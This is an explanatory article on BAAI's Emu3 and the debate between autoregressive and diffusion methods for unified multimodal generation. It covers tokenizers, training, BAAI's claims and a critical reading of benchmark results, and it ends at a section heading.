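# Emu3 and the contest between autoregression and diffusion for unified multimodal generation

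## How autoregression and diffusion generate images, and what a unified model is

Emu3 is an AI model that handles text, images and video all by autoregression, which means predicting the next item in a sequence, as the language models behind chatbots do. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a Chinese research institute, released it in 2024, and Nature published the work in early 2026. Most programs that make pictures and video instead use diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it over several steps. BAAI cites Emu3 to argue that autoregression should become the common method for generative AI. Other developers disagree, at least in practice, since many of their recent models use both methods at once.

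The disagreement stems from a long-standing split between image understanding and image generation. Understanding means answering in text about an image, and generation means producing one. *UniGRPO* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for image generation, describes the two as fields that developed separately, with autoregression dominant in understanding and diffusion in generation. A unified model does both tasks, so it must use one method or combine the two.

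### Generating one token at a time

An autoregressive model works on a sequence of tokens. In text, a token is a word or a piece of a word. In an image, it is a code that stands for a patch of the picture. Call the sequence x₁, x₂, …, x_N. The chain rule of probability splits the probability of the whole sequence into a product of smaller predictions:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_N | x₁, …, x_N₋₁) = ∏ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

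The rule is exact, and it holds for any sequence in any order. Error comes in only when a neural network has to estimate each factor. During training the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that really came next. Added up over the sequence, this is the cross-entropy loss, which Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Multimodal Understanding and Generation Models*, a survey of the field, write with θ for the network's parameters:

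L(θ) = −∑ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁; θ)

A very small image can illustrate the procedure. It has four patches in a 2×2 grid, which the model processes from left to right and top to bottom. Each patch has one of four codes: 0 for all dark, 1 for all light, 2 for dark on the left and light on the right, and 3 for dark above and light below. The caption is "night sky over snow", and its text tokens come first in the sequence.

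After processing the caption, the network gives code 0 a probability of 0.7 for the first patch and spreads the rest over the other codes. The program draws at random from these probabilities and gets 0. Given the caption and that first 0, the network gives code 0 a probability of 0.9 for the second patch, and the program draws 0 again. For the third patch, the first in the bottom row, the network gives code 1 a probability of 0.8, and the program draws 1. For the fourth, it gives code 1 a probability of 0.95, and the program draws 1 again. The finished sequence is 0, 0, 1, 1, which represents an image that is dark on top and light below. The sequence's probability given the caption is 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95, or about 0.48. If this were a training image, the loss would be −ln 0.48, or about 0.74.

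Plain next-token generation calls the network once per token, so the four tokens above took four calls, and an image of a thousand tokens would need a thousand. It also never changes a token it has already drawn. If the second draw had come out as 1, the network would have had to generate the remaining patches to fit a half-lit sky.

### Visual tokenizers and codebooks

Unlike text, images don't come in units that a model can list in a vocabulary. A model could predict raw pixel values one by one, but each value carries very little information about what the picture shows, and there are many to predict. *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2022) points out that a 256×256 colour image has 196,608 of them. Developers therefore train a visual tokenizer first. Its encoder turns each region of the image into a vector of numbers, finds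 the nearest entry in a fixed list called the codebook, and outputs only that entry's index. Its decoder turns a grid of indices back into pixels. The nearest-entry look-up comes from *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (2017), and *Taming Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2020) used such indices as the sequence for a transformer, the type of network also used in language models.

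The four codes from the snow scene can serve as a toy codebook. If 0 is dark and 1 is light, and a patch's four pixels are listed as top left, top right, bottom left, bottom right, then code 2 is (0, 1, 0, 1). A patch in a real photograph might have the values (0.1, 0.9, 0.2, 0.8). Its squared distance to code 2 is 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.10, and its squared distance to each of the other three codes is 1.50, so the tokenizer stores the patch as 2. The decoder later turns that 2 back into (0, 1, 0, 1), which keeps the edge between dark and light but loses the shading.

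Working tokenizers compare learned vectors instead of raw pixels, and their codebooks are far larger, but they lose detail in the same way. OpenAI's DALL-E, introduced in *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation* (Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues, 2021), codes a 256×256 image as a 32×32 grid of tokens, each one of 8,192 codes. Each token carries 13 bits, so all 1,024 fit into about 1.7 kilobytes, compared with 197 kilobytes for the raw pixels. According to the paper, the tokenizer sometimes lost or distorted details such as the texture of a cat's fur, the writing on a storefront and thin lines in an illustration. The transformer that predicts the tokens cannot restore these details. A stronger decoder can help somewhat by filling in plausible texture, and Yu and colleagues fine-tuned one of about 600 million parameters to sharpen their images.

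The alternative is to skip the rounding and keep the encoder's vectors. In *Next Token Prediction Towards Multimodal Intelligence*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) distinguish discrete tokens, which come from a finite codebook, from continuous tokens, which can take any value in a much larger space. Continuous tokens lose no information to rounding, but the network no longer has a finite list of options to assign probabilities to, so the cross-entropy loss above doesn't apply. Diffusion is the usual way to generate such vectors.

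### Removing noise from the whole image

The simplest version of diffusion to write down is flow matching, which *Improved Distributional Diffusion Models* (2026) classes as a specific form of diffusion model. Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Modeling*, use it for the images in a model that also writes text. Each training step takes an image, draws noise of the same size, picks a time t between 0 and 1, and mixes the two:

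z_t = (1 − t) · noise + t · data

At t = 0 the mixture is pure noise and at t = 1 it is the clean image. Along the straight line between them the velocity is constant, and it equals data minus noise. The network receives z_t, t and the caption, predicts the velocity v, and pays the squared error:

L = average of ‖ v(z_t, t, caption) − (data − noise) ‖²

Suppose a pixel's true value is 0.8 and its noise draw is −0.4. At t = 0.25 the mixture is 0.75 × (−0.4) + 0.25 × 0.8 = −0.1, and the velocity is 0.8 − (−0.4) = 1.2. Moving from −0.1 at that velocity for the remaining 0.75 of the time gives −0.1 + 1.2 × 0.75 = 0.8, the true value.

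Why not make the whole journey in one step, then? The network receives only the mixture, and many pairs of image and noise could have produced it. Under squared error its best prediction is the average velocity over all those pairs, as *LiFT* (2026) notes. At t = 0 the mixture holds no information about any particular picture, so the average velocity leads to the average of all pictures that fit the caption, which is a blur. After a short step the mixture favours some pictures over others, the average runs over fewer candidates, and the direction becomes more definite. Generation therefore starts from noise and takes many short steps, with a fresh prediction at each:

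z_(t+Δt) = z_t + Δt · v(z_t, t, caption)

Tong and colleagues take 25 of these steps, so Δt is 0.04. Every step changes every part of the image, and after the last one a pretrained decoder turns the result into pixels. This takes 25 model calls, compared with DALL-E's 1,024, but the calls require different amounts of computation. A diffusion call processes the whole image, while an autoregressive call adds one token and can reuse stored results for the tokens before it.

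Older diffusion models predict the noise instead of the velocity, but one can be converted into the other. *Learning Anisotropic Prediction Targets for Flow Models* (2026) gives closed formulas for turning a prediction of the noise, or of the clean image, into a velocity at any time strictly between 0 and 1. Most systems also use classifier-free guidance. During training, the developers remove the caption from some of the examples (10% for Tong and colleagues) so that the network learns to predict with and without it. During generation, the program amplifies the difference between the two predictions, which makes the image match the caption more closely. Autoregressive image models can also use guidance, as Yu and colleagues' model does.

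### From DALL-E to diffusion, and back in 2024

In February 2021, DALL-E applied the language-model method to images at scale. A transformer with 12 billion parameters learned from 250 million image-text pairs, each laid out as up to 256 text tokens followed by the 1,024 image tokens. Ramesh and colleagues reported that human judges found its image more realistic than an earlier model's 90% of the time, though each DALL-E image was the best of 512 candidates as ranked by a second network. That December, OpenAI got better results with diffusion. Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021), in *GLIDE*, trained a 3.5-billion-parameter diffusion model, plus a smaller one to enlarge its output, on DALL-E's dataset with roughly the same compute. Judges preferred the diffusion images to DALL-E's 87% of the time for photorealism and 69% for match to the caption. The shared dataset and similar compute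 make this an unusually fair comparison, but it doesn't isolate the two methods, because GLIDE also had classifier-free guidance, a newer technique, and DALL-E had to generate images through its lossy codebook. DALL-E 2 followed a few months later, using diffusion to generate pixels from a compact summary of the image. Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, tried both autoregression and diffusion for producing that summary from the caption, and diffusion did better at comparable model size with less training compute.

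Autoregressive image quality was still improving with scale. Google's Parti, by Yu and colleagues, improved consistently as it grew from 350 million to 20 billion parameters. It set a record of 7.23 on FID, which measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, so lower is better. But such models needed a lot of computation to run, since the number of tokens grows with the square of the image's side. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history, gives an example in which a single picture could take 30 seconds on one graphics processor. Diffusion became the default. Autoregression came back in 2024 mostly because of the success of language models. Models for understanding images were already built on them, so a generator in the same format could share their network, training software and scaling methods. In 2025, Zhao and colleagues still judged autoregressive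 images worse than diffusion images and said the appeal of autoregression was this structural fit with language models. Chameleon, Transfusion, Show-o and Emu3, which all put text and images through one transformer, appeared within months of each other.

### What "unified" can mean

All four count as unified models, a term for any model that both understands and generates more than one kind of data. Developers use "unified" in at least four senses. A system may have one network, with the same parameters for every task. It may have one training objective, such as next-token prediction, for all its data. It may use the same visual representation for the images it takes in and the images it generates. Or it may be unified only as a product, with several models behind a single chat window. *UniG2U-Bench* (2026), which tests whether unified models understand images better, calls this last kind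 agentic systems, in which completely different models handle understanding and generation.

Some models have only some of these properties. Janus has one autoregressive network but two image encoders, one for each task. UniAR, from *Unified Multimodal Autoregressive Modeling with Shared Context-Visual Tokenizer is Key to Unification* (2026), has one tokenizer and one autoregressive network, but it needs a diffusion model to turn the predicted tokens into pixels.

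| System | Network | Training objective | Visual representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emu3 | One transformer | Next-token prediction | One: discrete tokens |
| Janus | One transformer | Next-token prediction | Two: semantic features for understanding, discrete tokens for generation |
| Model of Tong and colleagues | One transformer, with some layers separate for text and images | Next-token prediction for text, flow matching for images | One: continuous features |
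| UniAR | A transformer and a diffusion decoder | Next-token prediction, with diffusion in the decoder | One: discrete tokens |
| UniDisc | One transformer | Discrete diffusion | One: discrete tokens |

Emu3 has the first three kinds of unity, apart from the separately trained tokenizer that every system of its type needs. *Emu3* (2024), BAAI's preprint, promotes this unity, stressing that the model uses neither diffusion nor a separately trained image encoder attached to a language model. UniDisc complicates BAAI's larger claim because it has one network, one objective and one token space without any autoregression. It turns text and images into tokens, corrupts both, and learns to restore both. An argument for unity therefore does not by itself support next-token prediction.

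Sharing parts does not guarantee that the parts help each other. The position paper *Beyond Structural Unification* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) calls a model structurally unified if it shares interfaces, tokens or parameters. It calls a model functionally unified only if the model beats a specialised or pre-unification reference on a weighted average of abilities and no essential ability falls by more than a preset tolerance. Its examples show how easily a model can fail the second definition. Fine-tuning the unified model BAGEL raised its score on MMMU, a test of college-level questions about images, from 0.519 to 0.526, but lowered its score on MM-Vet, another test of image understanding, from 65.9 to 61.2. The same kind of fine-tuning cut TokenFlow's score for following detailed image prompts from 71.29 to 22.16. Luo and colleagues concede that the models differ in data, starting point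 and method, so the drops cannot be attributed to sharing itself.

### The families of models

Six designs cover nearly all the systems in the dispute.

- Discrete autoregression predicts codebook tokens one after another, and the tokenizer's decoder turns them into pixels. Emu3, Chameleon and Janus work this way.
- Autoregression over continuous tokens also proceeds along a sequence, but each token is a vector of real numbers that a diffusion or flow-matching component draws from noise. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis via Next-Token Prediction* (2024) applies a flow-matching loss to each token in turn.
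- One transformer with two losses learns text by cross-entropy and images by diffusion, as Transfusion, BAGEL and the model of Tong and colleagues do.
- A language model followed by a diffusion model splits the work: the language model processes the request, and its output steers a separate image generator. Qwen-Image and OmniGen2 belong here, and so does the first model in BAAI's Emu series, which *Emu* (2023) describes.
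- Diffusion alone makes the image without an autoregressive stage and uses a text encoder only to take in the prompt, as Stable Diffusion does.
- Discrete diffusion starts from masked or corrupted tokens and restores many at a time. UniDisc and MMaDA treat text and images alike in this way.

Some models fit more than one category. Show-o, for instance, writes text autoregressively and makes images by discrete diffusion inside one transformer. Surveys also differ in how they classify models. Zhao and colleagues classify Qwen-Image and OmniGen2 as autoregressive because a language model forms the backbone. *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2025) classifies them as combinations of autoregression and diffusion because a diffusion model produces the image. The second classification is more useful for judging BAAI's claim, which is about how images are made,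 because the first would credit autoregression for images produced by diffusion.

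## How Emu3 works and what BAAI claims for it

Emu3 consists of a visual tokenizer and a single transformer, which is close to the simplest design a unified model can have. The technical details here come from BAAI's 2024 preprint, *Emu3*, and claims about what the *Nature* version adds come from BAAI's statements and press reports.

### From pixels to tokens

BAAI built Emu3's tokenizer on SBER-MoVQGAN, an open image tokenizer. Emu3's tokenizer produces one token for every 8×8 block of pixels, so a 512×512 image becomes 4,096 tokens. Each token is one of 32,768 codes. DALL-E's tokenizer also shrank images by a factor of eight in each direction, so for still images the main change is a codebook four times as large, which raises the information in each token from 13 bits to 15. The image takes 4,096 × 15 = 61,440 bits, or about 7.7 kilobytes, compared with 786 kilobytes for the raw pixels.

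For video, BAAI added layers to the encoder and decoder that combine information across neighbouring frames as well as neighbouring pixels. Four frames produce one 64×64 grid, so a four-frame clip takes the same 4,096 tokens as a still image, and the compression ratio rises from about 100 to about 410. This keeps video sequences short enough to handle, but each token now has to represent how a patch looks over four frames, or a sixth of a second at 24 frames a second.

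BAAI trained the tokenizer on videos and high-resolution images, using a combination of four losses. The first is the squared difference between the original and reconstructed pixels. The second compares the original and the reconstruction as a separate image-recognition network represents them, which comes closer to how similar they look to a person. The third is an adversarial loss, which is higher when a second network, trained to distinguish real images from reconstructions, can easily spot the tokenizer's output. The fourth, the commitment loss, keeps the encoder's vectors close to the codebook entries that replace them.

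### One transformer, one sequence

The transformer has 8 billion parameters and follows the design of Llama 2, Meta's open language model. The main change is a larger vocabulary of 184,622 entries, of which 32,768 are visual codes and the rest are text tokens and special markers. The network stores a vector of 4,096 numbers for each entry, so the visual codes add about 134 million parameters on the input side, less than 2% of the total. The network's 32 layers hold about 7 billion parameters and process every token in the same way, whether it represents text or part of an image.

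BAAI trained this network from scratch. Most image-understanding models of the time instead joined a pretrained language model to a pretrained image encoder such as CLIP, which had learned to match images with captions.

A training example for image generation begins with a marker for the start of the document, followed by the caption. A second marker opens the visual input, which starts with ordinary text giving the resolution and, for video, the frame rate and duration. A third marker precedes the visual tokens, and two closing markers end the visual input and the document. Because the transformer receives a flat list rather than a grid, BAAI also inserts a marker at each line break and each frame break. The resolution text and line markers let the same model handle images of different shapes.

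In part of the data, BAAI moves the caption to the end, after the visual tokens. The chain rule allows either order:

p(caption, image) = p(caption) · p(image | caption) = p(image) · p(caption | image)

When the caption comes before the image, the loss on the visual tokens trains the network to generate an image from a description, and when the caption comes after, the loss on the text tokens trains it to describe an image. Emu3 thus unifies generation and understanding by using the same loss and parameters for both and changing only the order of the sequence.

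There is one adjustment to the loss. BAAI gives visual tokens half the weight of text tokens, so that they don't dominate training:

L(θ) = −∑ wᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁; θ), with wᵢ = 0.5 for visual tokens and 1 for text

Halving the weight of visual tokens changes little for a single captioned image. If the caption has 100 tokens and the image 4,096, the visual tokens' share of the total weight falls from 97.6% to 95.3%. The effect is larger across the whole training mixture, which also includes pure text, because each image then counts half as much relative to that text.

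### Why a clip lasts five seconds

Emu3 natively generates five-second video clips at 24 frames a second, or 120 frames per clip. The tokenizer groups these frames into 30 sets of four. Each set takes 4,096 tokens at a resolution of about 512×512, so a clip takes 30 × 4,096 = 122,880 tokens. The transformer's context length, the longest sequence it accepts, is 131,072 tokens, which leaves 8,192 for everything else. Row and frame markers take up roughly 1,950 of those, and the caption and other markers have to fit into the rest. A six-second clip would not fit because it would need 147,456 tokens.

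Long sequences also require a lot of memory and computation. To avoid repeating work, the transformer stores intermediate results for every earlier token. Based on Emu3's published dimensions, each layer stores two vectors of 1,024 numbers per token, for a total of 65,536 numbers across 32 layers. At two bytes per number, the stored results for a full five-second clip take up about 16 gigabytes of memory. They would take up 64 gigabytes if BAAI had not used a common technique in which groups of four attention heads (the units that relate tokens to one another) share one set of stored results. Generating the clip also takes nearly 123,000 calls to the model, at one call per token.

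In its image tests, BAAI sampled each token from only the 16,384 most probable entries and used classifier-free guidance, which doubles the number of predictions.

Emu3 has to generate longer videos in pieces, using the end of each clip as the start of the next. BAAI's researchers write that this can continue indefinitely, but the successful result they report is extending a two-second clip by eight seconds. At a resolution of about 512×512, those ten seconds take 245,760 tokens, nearly twice the context length, so the network has to generate the last frames without access to the first ones.

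### Data and pre-training

The text came from a Chinese and English collection that BAAI assembled for its earlier Aquila language models. The images came from the open web, other image generators and BAAI's own holdings. BAAI discarded images smaller than 512×512 and used an automatic aesthetic score to remove unattractive ones, though it kept some low-scoring images that were colourful and had little text. It added millions of charts, tables and text-heavy images to train image understanding. For video, it cut footage into scenes and dropped clips with too much text, too little or too much motion, or a low aesthetic score.

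Most web images don't have detailed captions, so BAAI generated new ones. It had GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that takes images as input, caption about a million images, and used these captions to fine-tune its own earlier model, Emu2. Emu2 then captioned the rest, and a version of it with further training captioned the video. "From scratch" therefore means that Emu3's parameters started out random, though some of the knowledge in its training captions came from models that had started from pretrained parts. According to BAAI, the long captions also made Emu3 better at following long prompts than short ones, and in some tests BAAI had GPT-4V expand the short prompts.

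Pre-training had two stages. The first used only text and images, with a context of 5,120 tokens, enough for one image and a caption of several hundred words. The second added video and raised the context to 131,072 tokens. The preprint gives no total for training tokens or computing time, so readers cannot compare how much training Emu3 and a diffusion model of similar quality needed.

### Two branches of post-training

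After pre-training, BAAI trained the model further in two separate directions.

For generation, BAAI continued next-token training on selected high-quality images and videos, with the loss on the visual tokens only. BAAI calls this quality fine-tuning. It chose the images by the average of three automatic scores that estimate human preference, and raised the resolution from 512 to 720 pixels. A 720×720 image is a grid of 90×90, or 8,100 tokens, so generating one takes nearly twice as many calls to the model as generating a 512×512 image.

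Next came direct preference optimisation, a method from language models that trains on pairs of outputs, one preferred and one rejected. BAAI had the fine-tuned model make eight to ten outputs for each prompt, and three people rated them for visual appeal and match to the prompt. The best became A and the worst became B. In its standard form the loss is

L = −log σ( β · [ log (p(A) / p₀(A)) − log (p(B) / p₀(B)) ] )

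where p is the probability under the model in training, p₀ is the probability under a frozen copy from before this stage, β is a constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts any number into one between 0 and 1. At the start the two models agree, the bracket is zero and the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1, and training raises the log-probability of A by 5 and lowers that of B by 5. The bracket becomes 10, σ(1) is 0.73 and the loss drops to 0.31.

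The method suits an autoregressive model because the log-probability of an image is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, which the network already computes. A diffusion model doesn't provide this number directly, so developers have to approximate it. Decoding an image to pixels and encoding it again can give different tokens, so BAAI saved the original tokens of every candidate. It also kept the ordinary next-token loss alongside the preference loss. Human raters preferred the result, although most automatic scores fell slightly.

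For understanding, BAAI started again from the pre-trained model and trained it in two stages. The first stage used images paired with text, mixed with pure text, and this time BAAI ignored the loss on the visual tokens. The second used questions and answers about images to teach the model to follow instructions. In the second stage, images between 512×512 and 1,024×1,024 kept their original resolution, so the largest took 16,384 tokens.

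### What "solely" leaves out

BAAI's researchers describe Emu3 as "trained solely with next-token prediction". That is true of the transformer's pre-training, but several other parts of the system work differently.

None of the four losses used to train Emu3's tokenizer involves predicting a next token, yet the tokenizer's decoder produces every pixel the user sees. An image's fine texture therefore depends partly on a network trained adversarially. Most diffusion models also work on compressed images and need a separately trained decoder, so this is hardly an argument for diffusion.

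The split in post-training matters more to whether Emu3 is "unified". BAAI's published scores for generation and understanding come from different versions of the model, which it released separately as a generation model and a chat model (Gong, 2024, *Chinese AI Model Emu3 Handles Text, Image, Video Seamlessly*). Emu3 is a single network until the end of pre-training. After that it is two networks with the same architecture, both derived from the pre-trained one. The preprint doesn't show that one set of final parameters can do both tasks at the published level, and it includes no test of whether learning one task helped with the other.

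According to an appendix to *Emu3*, BAAI passed the generated video clips through two more models before evaluating them. The first stabilises the picture and was trained to turn clips from Emu3's tokenizer back into the original footage. The second enlarges the picture by a factor of four. BAAI based the stabiliser on Stable Video Diffusion's autoencoder, which converts between pixels and compressed vectors. The stabiliser involves no denoising steps, so it is still true that Emu3 generates video without diffusion. But the video scores measure the combined output of three models, only one of which predicts tokens.

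### Release and publication in *Nature*

BAAI made the models and code public in September 2024 and formally launched Emu3 on 21 October. Jiang, in the *South China Morning Post*, described BAAI as a state-backed non-profit. Early reactions were mostly about the simplicity of the design. Jack Clark, who works at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter *Import AI 386* that he found no "particular magic" in Emu3. He considered it notable for producing compelling output without complicated architectural tricks, and expected developers to add sound, radar and 3D data to such models in the same way. Gong quotes two enthusiastic consultants and entrepreneurs from social media, who welcomed a way to avoid joining diffusion models to language models. None of these commenters had run a comparison.

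The *Nature* paper, "Multimodal learning with next-token prediction for large multimodal models", has a more cautious title than the preprint, which was subtitled "Next-Token Prediction is All You Need". It went online on 28 January 2026, according to a round-up of that day's papers, *破纪录!华人学者一天发表了22篇Nature论文* (Wang, 2026), which names BAAI's chairman, Huang Tiejun, and its president, Wang Zhongyuan, as corresponding authors. That was 29 January in Beijing, and Peking University's *PKU Publishes 6 Papers in Top Journals within 48 Hours* (2026) gives the date as 28 to 29 January. An interview with Huang, which appears in English as Geopolitechs' *BAAI Chairman Huang Tiejun*, dates the paper to February.

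Huang said in the interview that BAAI completed the work in the *Nature* paper in 2024, with the first version of Emu3. The paper therefore doesn't cover the larger successor, Emu3.5, although press coverage has confused the two. Leiphone's report on BAAI's annual conference, *2026北京智源大会开幕* (2026), attributes the paper to Emu3.5 in one passage and to Emu3 in another.

By these accounts, the journal version goes beyond the preprint in at least one respect. Huang said that BAAI adapted Emu3 to also output robot actions as tokens, and that the resulting model matched specialised systems on CALVIN, a test of robot manipulation. The interview's introduction also mentions content that combines several kinds of data. *以统一架构让AI学会“接龙” 我科学家为人工智能打造“通用大脑”* (Jin, 2026), a report for the newspaper *Guangming Daily*, describes this as a series of pictures, each with text, as in a comic strip.

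In China the publication became a matter of prestige. Jin called it the first original large-model result led by a Chinese research institution to appear in *Nature* itself, and reported that the journal's editors considered it significant for building scalable, unified systems. In an interview with Dong (2026), *对话智源王仲远：视频生成不等于世界模型*, Wang Zhongyuan said the paper represented academic recognition of BAAI's technical route. That is a lot to infer from acceptance by a journal, which is a reason to trust the experiments but doesn't require reviewers to decide which method the whole field should adopt.

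### Three claims of different strength

BAAI's claims about Emu3 range from modest to sweeping, and readers can easily misread evidence for the modest claim as support for the others.

In most of its formal statements, BAAI makes only the modest claim that autoregression can handle both understanding and generation at a competitive level. In the launch statement reported by CGTN (2024), Wang Zhongyuan said that Emu3 validates next-token prediction as "a powerful paradigm for multimodal models". One model is enough to prove this claim if its results are competitive. The claim was worth proving because, according to BAAI, Chameleon, an earlier model of the same type, didn't match specialised models.

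BAAI also makes the stronger claim that autoregression is the better route. It argues in the preprint that next-token prediction is "not only viable but also advantageous" for general multimodal intelligence, mainly because a system that handles only tokens is simpler and so easier to scale up. Emu3 alone can't establish this, because it differs from the diffusion models BAAI compares it with in size, data, captions and training, and BAAI did not train a diffusion model on Emu3's data. It's also unclear what "better" means. In the interview with Geopolitechs, Huang called diffusion models excellent for generating images and video, and accepted that specialised designs can work well for a single kind of data, but objected to needing a new design for each kind, which "cannot be called general intelligence". On that view, autoregression could be the better route even if it produced slightly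 worse pictures.

In BAAI's strongest claim, Huang said the institute had reached a consensus that autoregression is "the only universal path capable of handling all modalities". This is a claim about every alternative, so proving it would take a reason why the alternatives must fail, or a long record of serious attempts that did, and no number of successful autoregressive models could substitute for that. A single system that handled text, images and video equally well without autoregression would refute it. Earlier in the same interview, Huang was more cautious, calling the idea that next-token prediction could extend to all kinds of data "still just our belief", which BAAI had to keep testing.

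The claim also depends on how broadly one defines autoregression. In the narrow sense, it means predicting discrete tokens one by one, as Emu3 does. In the broad sense, it means generating any sequence part by part, which would include a model that uses diffusion to produce a video frame by frame. The broad version of the claim is easier to defend, but it doesn't exclude diffusion. The difference matters because of BAAI's own plans. In June 2026, Wang Zhongyuan told Dong that BAAI had largely worked out the multimodal route and would leave the rest to industry. Its new models would predict the next physical state of the world instead of the next token, using a shared space of internal representations from which different kinds of data can be decoded. That may still be autoregression in the broad sense, but it's not obviously the method of the *Nature* paper.

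### Huang's argument that diffusion cannot model language

Huang argues that a general method has to handle language and that diffusion, the main alternative to autoregression, can't. Huang describes diffusion as imitating a physical process, like ink dispersing in water, and running it backwards. On this account, diffusion produces realistic pictures but doesn't focus on the relationships between the objects in them, and language consists of such relationships. The characters and events of a novel form a network far more complex than the interactions of molecules or pixels, and Huang says diffusion can neither capture the deep logical connections between words nor infer what happens next.

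The argument has a problem where it moves from ink to language. Earlier in the interview, Huang explained how a model follows clues across dozens of chapters of *Dream of the Red Chamber*, a classic Chinese novel. He credited the transformer, which can relate any two tokens in a sequence. But a transformer can be trained with either autoregression or diffusion. Many diffusion models are transformers that relate every part of an image to every other part at each step. If the transformer is what captures long-range relationships, that ability isn't unique to autoregression.

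The ink argument is better when limited to diffusion with continuous noise, which is an awkward fit for text. A pixel with a little noise added is a slightly different shade and still a valid pixel, but there is nothing halfway between "bridge" and "river" for a network to clean up. Discrete diffusion avoids the problem by hiding whole tokens. Given "The bridge, which the flood had [blank], reopened in spring", such a model can use the words on both sides of the gap, while a left-to-right model has only the words before it. To continue a story, the discrete diffusion model fills in a row of hidden tokens placed after the last sentence. Nothing in Huang's argument shows that this can't work, and UniDisc and MMaDA already treat text this way, though experiments are needed to show how well they do it.

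Huang also argues for autoregression on the grounds that every intelligent system uses the past to infer the future. Animals use experience to decide whether to flee, and people use historical data to forecast the economy. This argument fits video and robot control, where events have an order in time, better than it fits still images. The top-left patch of an image does not come before the bottom-right patch in time, and Emu3 generates it first only because BAAI chose to list patches in that order. BAAI later gave up this order for speed. *Emu3.5* (2025), its report on the successor model, introduces a discrete diffusion step to replace token-by-token generation.

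## Emu3's benchmark results and what they can show

BAAI's evidence that autoregression can compete consists mostly of benchmark tables. These mainly compare Emu3 with SDXL, a Stable Diffusion model from July 2023, for image generation; OpenSora 1.2, an open diffusion model, for video generation; and LLaVA-1.6, which joins a language model to the CLIP image encoder, for understanding. *Emu3* reports that the model beats all three, but some of the margins are very small and other wins depend on how BAAI ran the test.

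### Short prompts and the rewriter

GenEval tests whether an image contains what the prompt asked for. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as 553 short prompts in six categories: one object, two objects, counting, colour, position, and colour attribution (giving each of two objects its own colour). A detection network detects the objects, CLIP identifies their colours, and a program compares the positions of the boxes around them. The overall score is the average pass rate across the six categories.

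Emu3's headline score is 0.66, which is above SDXL (0.55) and Transfusion (0.63), about level with DALL-E 3 (0.67), and well below Stable Diffusion 3 (0.74). BAAI got this score by having GPT-4V expand each prompt before passing it to Emu3. On the original prompts, Emu3 scored 0.54, just below SDXL and 0.09 below Transfusion. That lower score appears only in an appendix.

| System | How it makes images | GenEval, original prompts | GenEval, rewritten prompts | DPG-Bench | FID on COCO (lower is better) |
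|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emu3 | Autoregression | 0.54 | 0.66 | 80.60 | 12.8 |
| Emu3 after preference optimisation | Autoregression | 0.52 | 0.64 | 81.60 | 19.3 |
| Chameleon | Autoregression | 0.39 | – | – | 26.74 |
| Transfusion | Diffusion | 0.63 | – | – | 6.78 |
| SDXL | Diffusion | 0.55 | – | 74.65 | – |
| DALL-E 3 | Diffusion | – | 0.67 | 83.50 | – |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Diffusion | 0.74 | – | 84.08 (Medium version) | – |

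It was reasonable for BAAI to rewrite the prompts, since Emu3 was trained on long captions. Emu3's 0.66 is fairly compared with DALL-E 3's 0.67, which also comes from rewritten prompts. Comparing it with SDXL's 0.55, which comes from the original prompts, is unfair because rewriting helps diffusion models too. When Kamath and colleagues used longer versions of the same prompts, the GenEval score of FLUX.1-dev, a diffusion model from August 2024, rose from 62.9 to 79.6 on a 100-point scale, and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium's rose from 69.8 to 79.2. Emu3's gain of 12 points lies between those two gains. Kamath and colleagues didn't try rewritten prompts with SDXL, which wasn't trained for them, so it's unclear how much it would have gained.

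Most of Emu3's improvement came in position, where its score rose from 0.17 to 0.49, and colour attribution, where it rose from 0.21 to 0.45. Its scores for single objects and colours barely changed. Position and colour attribution both test how two objects relate or differ, which a longer prompt can spell out in several ways. GPT-4V's rewriting therefore accounts for part of the 0.66 score. Rewriting also helped on T2I-CompBench, which tests whether colours, shapes and textures end up on the right objects. Emu3 beat SDXL on all three with rewriting, but without it won only on texture (0.62 to 0.56) and lost on colour (0.61 to 0.64) and shape (0.47 to 0.54).

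GenEval's automatic judge also makes mistakes. Kamath and colleagues point out that it would probably fail a correct picture of a suitcase under a table, because the boxes around the two objects overlap too much. *Echo-4o* (2025) notes that the detector often fails to recognise a green hot dog, because hot dogs are rarely green. Kamath and colleagues collected over 23,000 human judgments of images from eight models. On the original prompts, GenEval's score was 3.1 points too low for SDXL, 5.4 too low for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and 10.1 too low for FLUX.1-dev. These errors differ from model to model, and all three are larger than the one-point gap between Emu3 and SDXL. Emu3 was not among the eight models, so its error is unknown.

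### Long prompts

DPG-Bench uses long, detailed prompts, and Emu3 needs no rewriter here. A second model answers a list of questions about each image, such as whether an object is present and has the right attributes, and the score reflects how many answers match the prompt. Emu3 scored 80.60, six points above SDXL, which is its clearest win over that model on an automatic image test.

However, the win may have little to do with autoregression. SDXL receives its prompts through CLIP, and Kamath and colleagues note that CLIP can handle only 77 text tokens, so the end of a long prompt may never reach the image generator. A diffusion model with a better text encoder could avoid that problem. BAAI's appendix lists several diffusion models that did about as well as Emu3 or better: PixArt-Sigma scored 80.54, DALL-E 3 83.50, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium 84.08 and Playground v3 87.04. DPG-Bench's scores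 can also differ from human ratings. *DynEval* (2026), which introduces a competing evaluation model, shows examples.

### Why FID got worse when people liked the images more

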